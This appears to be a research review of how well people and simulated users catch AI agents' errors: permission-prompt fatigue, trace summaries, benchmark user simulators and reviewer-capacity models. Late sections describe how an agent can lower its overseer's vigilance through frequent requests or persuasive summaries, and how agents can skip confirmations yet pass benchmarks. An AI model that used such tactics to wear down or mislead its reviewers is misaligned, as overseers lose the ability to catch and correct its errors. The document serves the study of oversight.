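Most people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but often they just reran the given example or asked the agent to look again. To expose the billing error with a test, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the balance came to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

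Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Programming skill seemed to help too. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Prior use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

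Detection rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. Between the halves, after three tasks, participants learned which defects they had missed, and one said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The higher rate may therefore better reflect how people behave in a test than how they behave at work, where they don't get this feedback.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

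Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants objected to correct code, so we can't calculate d′ or tell whether the improvement in the second half came from better judgement or greater suspicion.

### When a clearer display raises confidence

If people miss errors because an agent's records are long and tedious, a better summary might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) explored this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and keeps a trace, a record of its steps in text and screenshots.

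In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the trace by asking people to judge answers the agent had already produced. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

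Each summary came with different questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process prominent while hiding mistakes in carrying it out.

For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with a version of the original, balancing the questions between the two. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each interface. They rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the original and none with the new one. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original.

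Confidence changed more than detection did. On a seven-point scale, people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the original interface to 4.8 with the new one. Their confidence in the correct answers they accepted was 5.1 with the original and 4.7 with the new one.

With the original interface, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted an error, and a team could have used that signal to decide which answers needed a second reviewer. The new interface removed the signal. People missed only 11 errors with each interface, so the true change could be much smaller, but an evaluator who relied on users' confidence would have concluded that the redesign had improved oversight.

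### Avoiding harm without noticing it

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. Each of 16 test websites had one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

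According to the article's text, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation under oversight in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the published rates improved in ten, stayed the same in four and worsened in two. Even the improvements are hard to credit to the overseer, because Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself in an earlier test.

In that test's other five tasks, Operator stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so these are a better measure of what a person adds. Overseers avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. The overseers' rate ranged from 25% to 82% across tasks, and was lowest for a website that misled users into thinking they had to register.

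People avoided more harm when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of responses, up from 59%. Several overseers looked only at the item or browser tab that the agent had chosen. Overseers often avoided the manipulation because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

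This looks more like a low threshold for stopping than an ability to recognise dark patterns. Every website in the study was manipulative, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks the same caution would have ended.

### How often anyone is watching

These experiments put an agent's work in front of people, but in practice overseers may never look at that work during the run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched a run as it happened, most never chose to read the agent's reasoning, and they skimmed when they did look.

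The researchers suspect this was partly because developers had broken their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Some developers had also found that correcting an agent mid-run didn't work, so they had to stop it and start again. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are elsewhere. Agents now work for much longer without interruption, which makes watching a whole run even less practical.

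Developers did most of their checking after the agent had done the work. One who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer who relied on passing tests would miss every silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

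People do supervise agents live when the agents control laboratory equipment. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a lead agent and several subordinate agents on three experiments. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' recorded errors. The agents also caught their own and one another's mistakes, so the remaining errors did not necessarily do damage. Errors that nobody noticed were not recorded, so the percentages measure the person's share of the errors the team caught more than the rate at which the person detected errors.

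### Detection by kind of error and review

People caught a larger share of errors when their whole task was to judge finished work than when they answered prompts while doing something else. But errors were also far more common in the reviewing tasks, and the researchers chose them in different ways. Catch rates for silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% in a single experiment, so the choice of errors could account for much of the difference between the rows below.

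| Kind of error | Kind of review | Study | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous command | Permission prompt, all sessions | Anthropic | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Clearly dangerous command | Permission prompt, early in session | Anthropic | About 17% | Not reported |
| Clearly dangerous command | Permission prompt, after 50 or more others | Anthropic | About 5% | Not reported |
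| Wrong assertion about code | Judging one assertion at a time | Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% |
| Silent defect in code | Reviewing finished code, with tests that pass | Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% (8% to 75% by task) | Not reported |
| Obvious defect in code | Reviewing finished code, with tests that fail | Dissanayake and colleagues | No separate rate; tests had to pass | Not reported |
| Wrong answer from a web agent | Flowchart of the agent's steps | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 39% | 8% |
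| Wrong answer from a web agent | Text summary with linked evidence | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 52% | 17% |
| Wrong answer from a web agent | Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 65% | 0% |
| Wrong answer from a web agent | Full trace, original interface | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 54% | 8% |
| Wrong answer from a web agent | Full trace, new interface | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 54% | 0% |
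| Dark pattern that Operator did not avoid by itself | Watching a recorded run | Tang and colleagues | 25% to 82% avoided, not always noticed | Not measured |

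## How benchmarks simulate an overseer

Testing every agent with real people is slow and expensive, so many interactive benchmarks have a language model play the user. Designers mostly need this simulated user to make requests and answer questions. If it can also object to the agent's plans, it is an overseer too, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate that the designers may never have measured.

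A simulated user starts with a prompt that describes a person and a goal, such as a customer who wants to exchange a shirt for a larger one. The prompt usually includes private information the agent has to ask for, such as which of two shirts the customer means. The benchmark's software passes each of the agent's messages to the simulated user and sends back the reply, until one side ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a length limit.

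Suppose the agent picks the blue shirt when the customer meant the red one. The simulated customer won't object if its prompt doesn't mention a colour, if the agent writes only "I'll process the exchange now" without naming the shirt, or if the prompt allows the customer only to answer direct questions. In each case the detection rate is zero, however capable the model playing the customer is.

### Confirmation in τ-bench

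Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed τ-bench to test whether agents can follow a company's rules while talking to a customer. Its retail rules let the simulated customer approve or refuse any cancellation, modification, return or exchange, because the agent must list the details and get the customer's explicit confirmation before going ahead.

The customer has its own instructions and reads the agent's messages, but can't see the agent's tool calls or the database. It can therefore catch an error in a proposal, such as the wrong shirt, but it can't tell when an agent describes the right exchange and then carries out a different one. If the agent skips the confirmation, the customer has no chance to object.

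Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation* that a run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has given the customer the required information. An agent can therefore pass if it makes the right exchange without asking the customer first, even though this breaks the rule. It can also pass if it proposes the wrong exchange and corrects it after the customer objects.

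The simulated customer's mistakes can also count against the agent. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same retail task was below 25%. Some of that inconsistency may arise because the customer notices different things each time. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the original simulator. The team found errors in 16% of conversations in a new telecoms domain, where they constrained the customer's behaviour.

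### Restricting what the user can say

Later benchmarks give the simulated user a narrower job. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which an agent using everyday apps has to consult its user, for example because a price has gone up and the user wanted to approve any increase. For each task, the simulated user has a fixed set of questions and answers. When the agent asks a question, the model playing the user decides whether it matches one in the set. If it does, the model gives the corresponding answer in its own words. If not, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself".

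The main score counts a task as complete only if the agent also asked every question in the set, so an agent can't pass by skipping a required confirmation. But this user can't object to an error that the designers didn't foresee. If the agent asked whether to delete some old messages to make space, and the set had no answer to that, the user would tell it to decide for itself, which the agent could easily take as permission.

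MultiVerse simulates 35 real services, such as Gmail and Slack. In its multi-turn tasks, a simulated user has one or more details that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. The simulated user answers direct questions about those details and declines other questions. It may also correct a wrong value the agent states, but only if the agent hasn't acted on it yet or can still change the result.

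The word "may" in the simulator's guidelines leaves the detection rate undefined. If the user wants dinner at seven and the agent says it will book a table for eight o'clock, the simulator can correct the agent or let the mistake pass without violating the guidelines. Human reviewers found no violations in 97 of 100 conversations, but a simulator could achieve that by correcting every wrong value or none.

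The simulator also can't help an agent that never contacts it. In 29.5% of multi-turn attempts, the agent finished without consulting the simulated user. If errors were equally common in all attempts, and the simulated user caught 80% of them whenever the agent consulted it, it would catch 56% of errors overall. The true figure would be lower, because an agent that never asks for missing information is more likely to get the task wrong.

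In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules instead of a language model to make the overseer's decisions. Their testbed, Proactivity-Gym, is for agents that start useful work without waiting for a request. When the agent wants approval, it has to list the actions it proposes. A program then approves, declines or defers them based on the list, the time, the user's persona and what has happened so far. A language model only words the reply. The environment checks permission against the program's decision, so a badly worded reply can't authorise anything extra.

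The personas differ in what they delegate. In one scenario, the agent can prepare an order for a monitor and cable costing £160. The "Reviewer" wants the agent to ask before saving a plan or placing the order, the "Planner" wants it to ask only before placing the order, and the "Operator" lets it buy these items without asking. Buying them without approval is therefore an error with the Reviewer and the Planner but not with the Operator.

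A program with fixed rules can catch every unauthorised action in a request, and it doesn't get tired. But it refuses any action it doesn't recognise, which would include sensible ones the designers didn't think of. It also checks only whether the user allows a kind of plan, not whether the plan is good, so it can approve a poor one.

| Benchmark | What the simulated user knows | What it sees | When it can object |
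|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | The customer's goal and details | The agent's messages | In any reply |
| AppWorld-UL | The task and a set of questions and answers | The agent's questions | Only through a set answer |
| MultiVerse | The user's goal and hidden details | What the agent tells or asks it | Optional, if the agent states a wrong value that it can still change |
| Proactivity-Gym | The persona's approval rules | A list of proposed actions | At each approval request, when the user is available |

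### Changing the model that plays the user

An agent's success rate can differ depending on which language model plays the user, even when the benchmark's prompt stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout and three runs for each simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

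The failure rate therefore fell by 27%, from 33.0% to 24.1%, with no change to the agent. If the two customers differed only in how well they detected errors, the Sonnet 4.5 customer would have let through 27% fewer errors than the Sonnet 3.7 customer. But a customer can also prevent errors by explaining the request more clearly. Seshadri and colleagues add that newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations.

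AppWorld-UL's scores varied less. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2%, 41.8% or 44.5%, depending on which of three models played the user. Chance could explain much of that difference, since the standard error of a single score on 516 tasks could be as high as 2.2 percentage points. The simulated user's restricted role probably helps keep the scores stable, because looking up a set answer is easier than judging a proposal.

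Chen, Trivedi and colleagues also read 312 of the simulated user's replies and found 4 that were wrong, or 1.3%. They counted a reply as correct if a person with the same information would have answered in a similar way. By that standard, a user who tells the agent to "decide it yourself" just before a serious mistake may have answered correctly, so the 1.3% doesn't measure how often the simulated user fails to catch mistakes.

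### Comparing simulated users with people

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in five simulated runs to those it completed every time, so the average success rate in simulation was 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%, which looks close.

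The overall difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Five runs are too few to establish that a task is impossible. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each run will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. The small number of runs doesn't explain why success fell on the moderately difficult tasks, but with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could change the result a lot.

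The result also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. However many errors a person notices, they will stop fewer of them if the agent misunderstands their objections.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers, besides pushing back less than people, tended to give complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and cooperated more. Agents also succeeded more often with them. An agent may therefore make fewer errors with a simulated customer, while the customer may catch a smaller share of them, and the success rate combines both effects.

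Their score for reactions to errors compares how often people and the simulator show features such as emotional language and changes of strategy. For each feature, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, times 100. If people complained after 20% of errors, a simulator would score 67 whether it complained after 10% or 40%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a simulator is too trusting or too suspicious.

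A model that reacts to errors realistically can still produce unrealistic results. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 reacted most like people, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 17 percentage points across difficulty levels. For GPT-4o, which reacted less like people, the difference was about 10 points.

### Users who approve broken work

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed a session in which a person had asked an agent for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. The replay used a simulated user and two other agents. One agent made the images, while the other supplied only written prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", though nobody had told it to be lenient.

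They then tested whether existing methods for checking simulators would detect this kind of failure. They started with real sessions in which people and agents worked together on apps, games, documents and similar projects. A language model extracted a profile of the user from each session, covering their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. A simulator used the profile to repeat the session with a new agent. Unlike τ-bench's customer, this simulated user could read the text files the agent produced and summaries of any tool errors, and had instructions to accept work only when the evidence supported the agent's claims.

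The researchers then repeated each session with the same agent, starting files and opening request, but changed the simulator's instructions. In one version, the simulated user approved whatever the agent delivered, despite errors or missing requirements, and moved on to the next request. This user stayed polite and on topic. The researchers scored the careful and the approving users with measures adapted from four earlier studies, including the one by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. A good measure should give the careful user a higher score.

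Only one of the four sets of measures, SimulatorArena, reliably detected the change, through a score for writing style. Several other measures gave the approving users higher scores. One of them, from SWE-Together, gives higher scores for fewer corrections, and the careful users corrected the agent about seven more times per session. Approving users' correction counts were also closer to those of real users. The careful simulator apparently objected more often than people do, which made a less attentive one look more realistic.

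Teams may use such scores to decide which simulated sessions to keep. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore compared groups of sessions with only normal users to groups where some or all users had the altered instructions. The table shows the chance that the normal group would score higher. A perfect measure would get 1, random scoring would get 0.5, and a measure that always scored the altered group higher would get 0. The last two columns are for a second change, favouritism towards one agent.

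| Score | Half approve broken work | All approve broken work | Half favour one agent | All favour one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena, combined | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| VISTA, combined | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| SWE-Together, combined | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues' behaviour index | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| New measure: mix of user actions | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
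| New measure: agreement with a reference ranking | Not tested | Not tested | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Three of the four older scores were almost always higher for the group whose users all approved broken work than for the careful group. A team that kept the highest-scoring sessions would therefore have kept the ones with the least attentive overseers.

The new measure of user actions compares how often simulated and real users report bugs, ask for changes, tell the agent to continue and so on. It separated the two groups perfectly when all the users approved broken work, but was usually wrong when only half did. This is probably because users who object too often and users who never object can average out to a realistic rate of objection.

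People found the difference hard to spot too. Two raters compared pairs of replays and identified the one with the approving user 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when "unsure" counted as half right.

Another of the new measures comes close to signal detection theory. It takes the share of users' replies that are negative after the agent hits an execution error, and subtracts the share that are negative when there was no such error. This is roughly the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, although a reasonable request for a change also counts as negative. If Δ is this difference, the score is

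100 × (1 − |Δ(simulated) − Δ(real)| / 2)

Suppose real users react negatively to 50% of errors and 20% of other turns, so that Δ is 0.3. A simulator that never complains has a Δ of zero and scores 85 out of 100. One that complains about 90% of errors and 60% of other turns also has a Δ of 0.3, so it scores 100. To measure a simulator's vigilance, an evaluator would need the two rates separately and would have to include errors that don't produce an error message.

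### Users who favour one agent

In the favouritism test, the simulated user played down one agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. In signal detection terms, the user had a higher criterion for that agent than for the others. None of the four older sets of measures detected the favouritism.

A new measure ranks the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seem and compares the result with a reference ranking, using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08). For scale, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine agents changes τ by about 0.06.

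However, the method needs a trustworthy reference ranking, which is often what people run a benchmark to obtain. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators using a reference based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The simulator with the highest overall score, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had a τ of 0.44. SimulatorArena's simulator resembled real users less closely but had a τ of 0.67, so the most lifelike simulator was not the best at ranking agents.

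A lenient simulated user can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on how the benchmark calculates it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 20 of 100 tasks. A strict user catches 16 and a lenient one catches 4, and the agent fixes every error that the user catches. A benchmark that checks the final database will record 4 failures with the strict user and 16 with the lenient one. A benchmark that counts complaints will record 16 with the strict user and 4 with the lenient one.

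The new satisfaction ranking has the same problem. It adds points for acceptance and subtracts them for corrections and rejections, so an agent scores higher when its user misses its errors than when the user catches them in time.

### Varying only the overseer's attentiveness

Measuring the effect of an overseer's vigilance would require keeping the agent the same and changing only the overseer. AppWorld-UL includes an experiment that keeps the agent fixed but varies the user's helpfulness, without testing the user's attention to errors. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user withheld all the missing information, and 78.1% when Chen, Trivedi and colleagues gave it all the information at the start.

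Zhou, Hsu and colleagues came closer, because their replays tested the same agents with users at three levels of vigilance. Besides the careful and the approving users, they simulated users who stayed dissatisfied and kept asking for corrections even when the work met their requirements. A language model judged the finished work. The work met about 10 percentage points more of the requirements with approving users than with careful users (95% confidence interval 6 to 16), and it scored 8 points higher out of 100 for achieving the user's goal. With dissatisfied users, the goal score was 5 points lower than with careful users.

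Less vigilance appeared to produce better work, the opposite of what the formula p(1 − d) predicts. But approving users moved on quickly and may have got through more requests within the 30-message limit. The judge also saw the conversation, so a contented user could have made the same work look better. Repeated objections may also have led agents to break things that had worked.

A small experiment could separate these explanations. Testers would give one agent, with its model, software and instructions fixed, 200 tasks in an environment they can reset. They would run each task until the agent proposed an important action, replace that action with a plausible wrong one, such as a refund to the wrong account, and save the state. Every overseer could then start from the same 200 saved errors.

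The overseer would be a program that knows which errors the testers planted. It would object to each planted error with probability d and to any other action with probability f, and a language model would word the objection. Telling a model to be careful or careless would be simpler, but the testers wouldn't know in advance what rates those instructions would produce. They could set d to 0, 14% (about the rate for Anthropic's testers), 50%, 90% and 100%, and test each value with f at 0, 2% and 10%. These 15 settings would take 3,000 runs. To count the errors that took effect, a program would check the final database without reading the conversation.

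If every objection stopped an error for good, 50% of the planted errors would take effect when d, the overseer's chance of catching an error, is 50%, and 10% would take effect when d is 90%. With 200 errors per setting, the margins of error would be about 7 and 4 percentage points. More errors would take effect if the agent tried again after an objection, because each attempt gives the overseer another chance to miss the error. If the agent made up to three attempts and the overseer had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, 27% of the errors would take effect.

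Varying f separately would show how much harm false alarms do. If a task has 20 acceptable actions and f is 10%, the overseer makes two needless objections on average. If the agent responds to one in ten of these by replacing a correct action with a wrong one that takes effect, false alarms add 0.2 errors per task. That is twice the 0.1 that get through when the overseer catches 90% of the planted errors and the agent doesn't retry.

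The testers could then replace the program with a language model or a person, measure the replacement's detection and false-alarm rates on the same tasks, and compare the harm it lets through with the harm the program lets through at the same rates. The program catches serious and trivial errors equally often, so if a person with the same rates let through more harm, they would probably be missing serious errors more often than trivial ones.

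## When the agent changes how vigilant its overseer is

A human overseer's detection rate can be endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on the agent under test. A person might catch 90% of one agent's errors and 60% of another's, even if the errors are equally easy to spot, because the second agent has interrupted the person far more often. A programmed overseer, by contrast, can object to 90% of planted errors whichever agent it supervises.

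The rate of escaped errors is still p(1 − d), but d, the share of errors the overseer catches, is different for each agent. Evaluators who measure d with one agent and apply it to another can get the second agent's result wrong even if they know its error rate, p, exactly.

### How an agent can lower detection

An agent can lower its overseer's detection rate by asking too often, by rarely being wrong, or by describing its work too persuasively.

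Frequent requests can tire reviewers or teach them to click without reading. Some people turn the prompts off entirely, and detection falls to zero. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they do this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that turns repeated approvals into a standing rule could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

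Medical software had the same problem years earlier. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

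But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the following months. Clinicians seem to have ignored reminders because they came in bunches or contained nothing new, rather than because of general workload. If the same is true of permission prompts, asking ten times about the same harmless command may reduce an overseer's vigilance more than asking about ten different ones. The 30% figure doesn't carry over to agents, because accepting a reminder is not the same as catching an error, and the study compared clinicians without randomly assigning reminders.

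When an agent rarely errs, its overseer comes to trust it. Both the rarity of errors and the overseer's trust lowered detection in the experiments on visual search and automation. Even an ideal overseer would catch a smaller share of errors when they are rarer. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2.9, the best detection rate was 89% for an agent that errs in 5% of its actions, but 75% for one that errs in 1%. An evaluator who assumed 89% for both would think the second agent five times as safe as the first, when it is only about twice as safe.

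Persuasive summaries can make errors harder to see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an easy-to-approve code change can look much like a verified one. Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and tired overseers may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If training counts those approvals as successes, the model learns to write confident, simplified summaries, which overseers then scrutinize even less.

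Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. They cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them, but no case in which approvals from tired overseers made an agent's summaries more persuasive. Reassurance can also backfire. In the restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, elaborate accounts of careful checking led one model to reject nearly every correct answer.

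### Comparing agents with a fixed detection rate

Suppose agent A errs in 2% of its actions and asks for approval of every action. Agent B errs in 5% and asks only about its riskier actions, which include all its errors. Testers find that reviewers catch 90% of B's errors and assume the same for A, so they predict escaped-error rates of 0.2% for A and 0.5% for B. If A's constant requests have made reviewers less vigilant, so that they catch only 60% of its errors, A's true rate is 0.8%, and it does more harm than B despite making fewer errors.

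In general, the agent with the lower error rate loses its lead if

(1 − d_A) / (1 − d_B) > p_B / p_A

In the example, A's errors are four times as likely to escape, while B makes only two and a half times as many.

Fatigue matters much less if the overseer catches few errors to begin with. In Anthropic's study, detection fell from about 17% early in sessions to 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the share of dangerous commands that went undetected rose by a factor of only 1.14. A drop that large could reverse the ranking of two agents only if their error rates were within about 14% of each other.

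*READY or Not* illustrates how much can depend on a fixed rate of review success, the probability that a reviewed case ends correctly. Its method sends some of an agent's cases to a reviewer and uses a rate assumed in advance. Wang and colleagues highlight two systems in that work whose own accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

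The same reviewer would have to handle a third more cases from the first system than from the second, so review success probably wouldn't be equal for both. When *READY or Not* lowers the assumed review success from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rises by 23 percentage points. In practice, that extra work could lower review success further, which would send even more cases to review.

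### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, models how the number of requests affects the reviewer. A guard, which is software that decides which actions need a person's approval, gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action after a number of reviews, ℓ:

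r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to the same 125 actions used to measure agreement between reviewers. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked, so 83 counted as dangerous. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it. The table shows what share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

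| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at best share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as the guard sends more actions for review. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve. It was not observed in people, and fitting the curve to real reviewers remains future work. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything is also optimistic.

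For the inverted U to appear, the reviewer must tire, the guard must be able to separate risky actions from harmless ones at least roughly, and the two kinds must reach the reviewer mixed together. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of the dangerous actions they see, so an extra review does net harm only if it leaves them less alert for a more dangerous action later. If the guard's scores were random, or the reviewer could always take the riskiest actions first, reviewing everything would be best.

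The order of the 125 actions also affects the figures. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, the formula implies that the overseer would let through 61%, 52% and 36% of them under full review at the three capacities. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late in the sequence.

### Earlier models of tired and busy experts

Turan credits the main ideas to research on learning to defer, in which a system decides for each case whether to answer itself or pass the case to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method for experts who tire. A person's accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%.

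The person tires only from the cases passed to them, so each decision to defer a case affects how well they will handle later ones. FALCON learns to take this into account, and on four image datasets it outperformed methods that assume the person's accuracy is constant. But Zhang and colleagues simulated all the human performance, using the same family of curves that they designed FALCON to handle.

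*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method that divides possible fraud cases between a model and a team of analysts. It accounts for each analyst's strengths and the cost of each kind of mistake, and it treats the number of cases each analyst can take as a hard limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It assumes that an analyst with a limit of 50 cases is as reliable on the 50th as on the first, so it models limited time but not fatigue.

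Data from real people suggest that fatigue curves vary widely and that many people barely tire. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 everyday images. Only 18 of them had accuracy that fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second. One of the 18 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse, while another's accuracy collapsed briefly and recovered.

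Under Turan's formula, every reviewer's detection rate would fall by 24 to 56 percentage points from the first half of 200 reviews to the second, depending on capacity. The comparison with the workers is rough, because recognising a truck is easier than judging a command, and the workers had no "approve" button to press out of habit. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a steep decline is normal.

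Tired reviewers may also object more often, not less. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the false-positive rate rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning.

### The same calculation with measured rates

A version of Turan's calculation can start from Anthropic's figures for how often people refused dangerous commands. Suppose detection falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts, then stays at 5%. Suppose also that an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous, and a guard ranks four of those five among the 20 riskiest.

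If the reviewer sees only those 20, detection averages 14.6%, and they catch an average of 4 × 0.146 = 0.58 dangerous actions. If they see all 100 in mixed order, detection averages 8%, and they catch an average of 5 × 0.08 = 0.40.

| What the reviewer sees | Caught, of 5 | Escaped, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20 only | 0.58 | 4.42 |
| All 100, mixed order | 0.40 | 4.60 |
| All 100, riskiest 20 first | 0.65 | 4.35 |

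A reviewer who is shown a fifth as many actions catches almost 50% more errors, but most errors escape either way, and the number that escape falls by only 4%. An automated check that blocked 89% of the five dangerous actions would catch 4.45 of them.

The advantage also depends on how well the guard ranks actions by risk. If it placed only two of the five dangerous actions among the riskiest 20, the reviewer would catch 0.29 of them, fewer than if the reviewer saw every action. Putting the riskiest actions first gives the best result, but an agent that needs an answer before it can continue has to ask in the order the actions arise.

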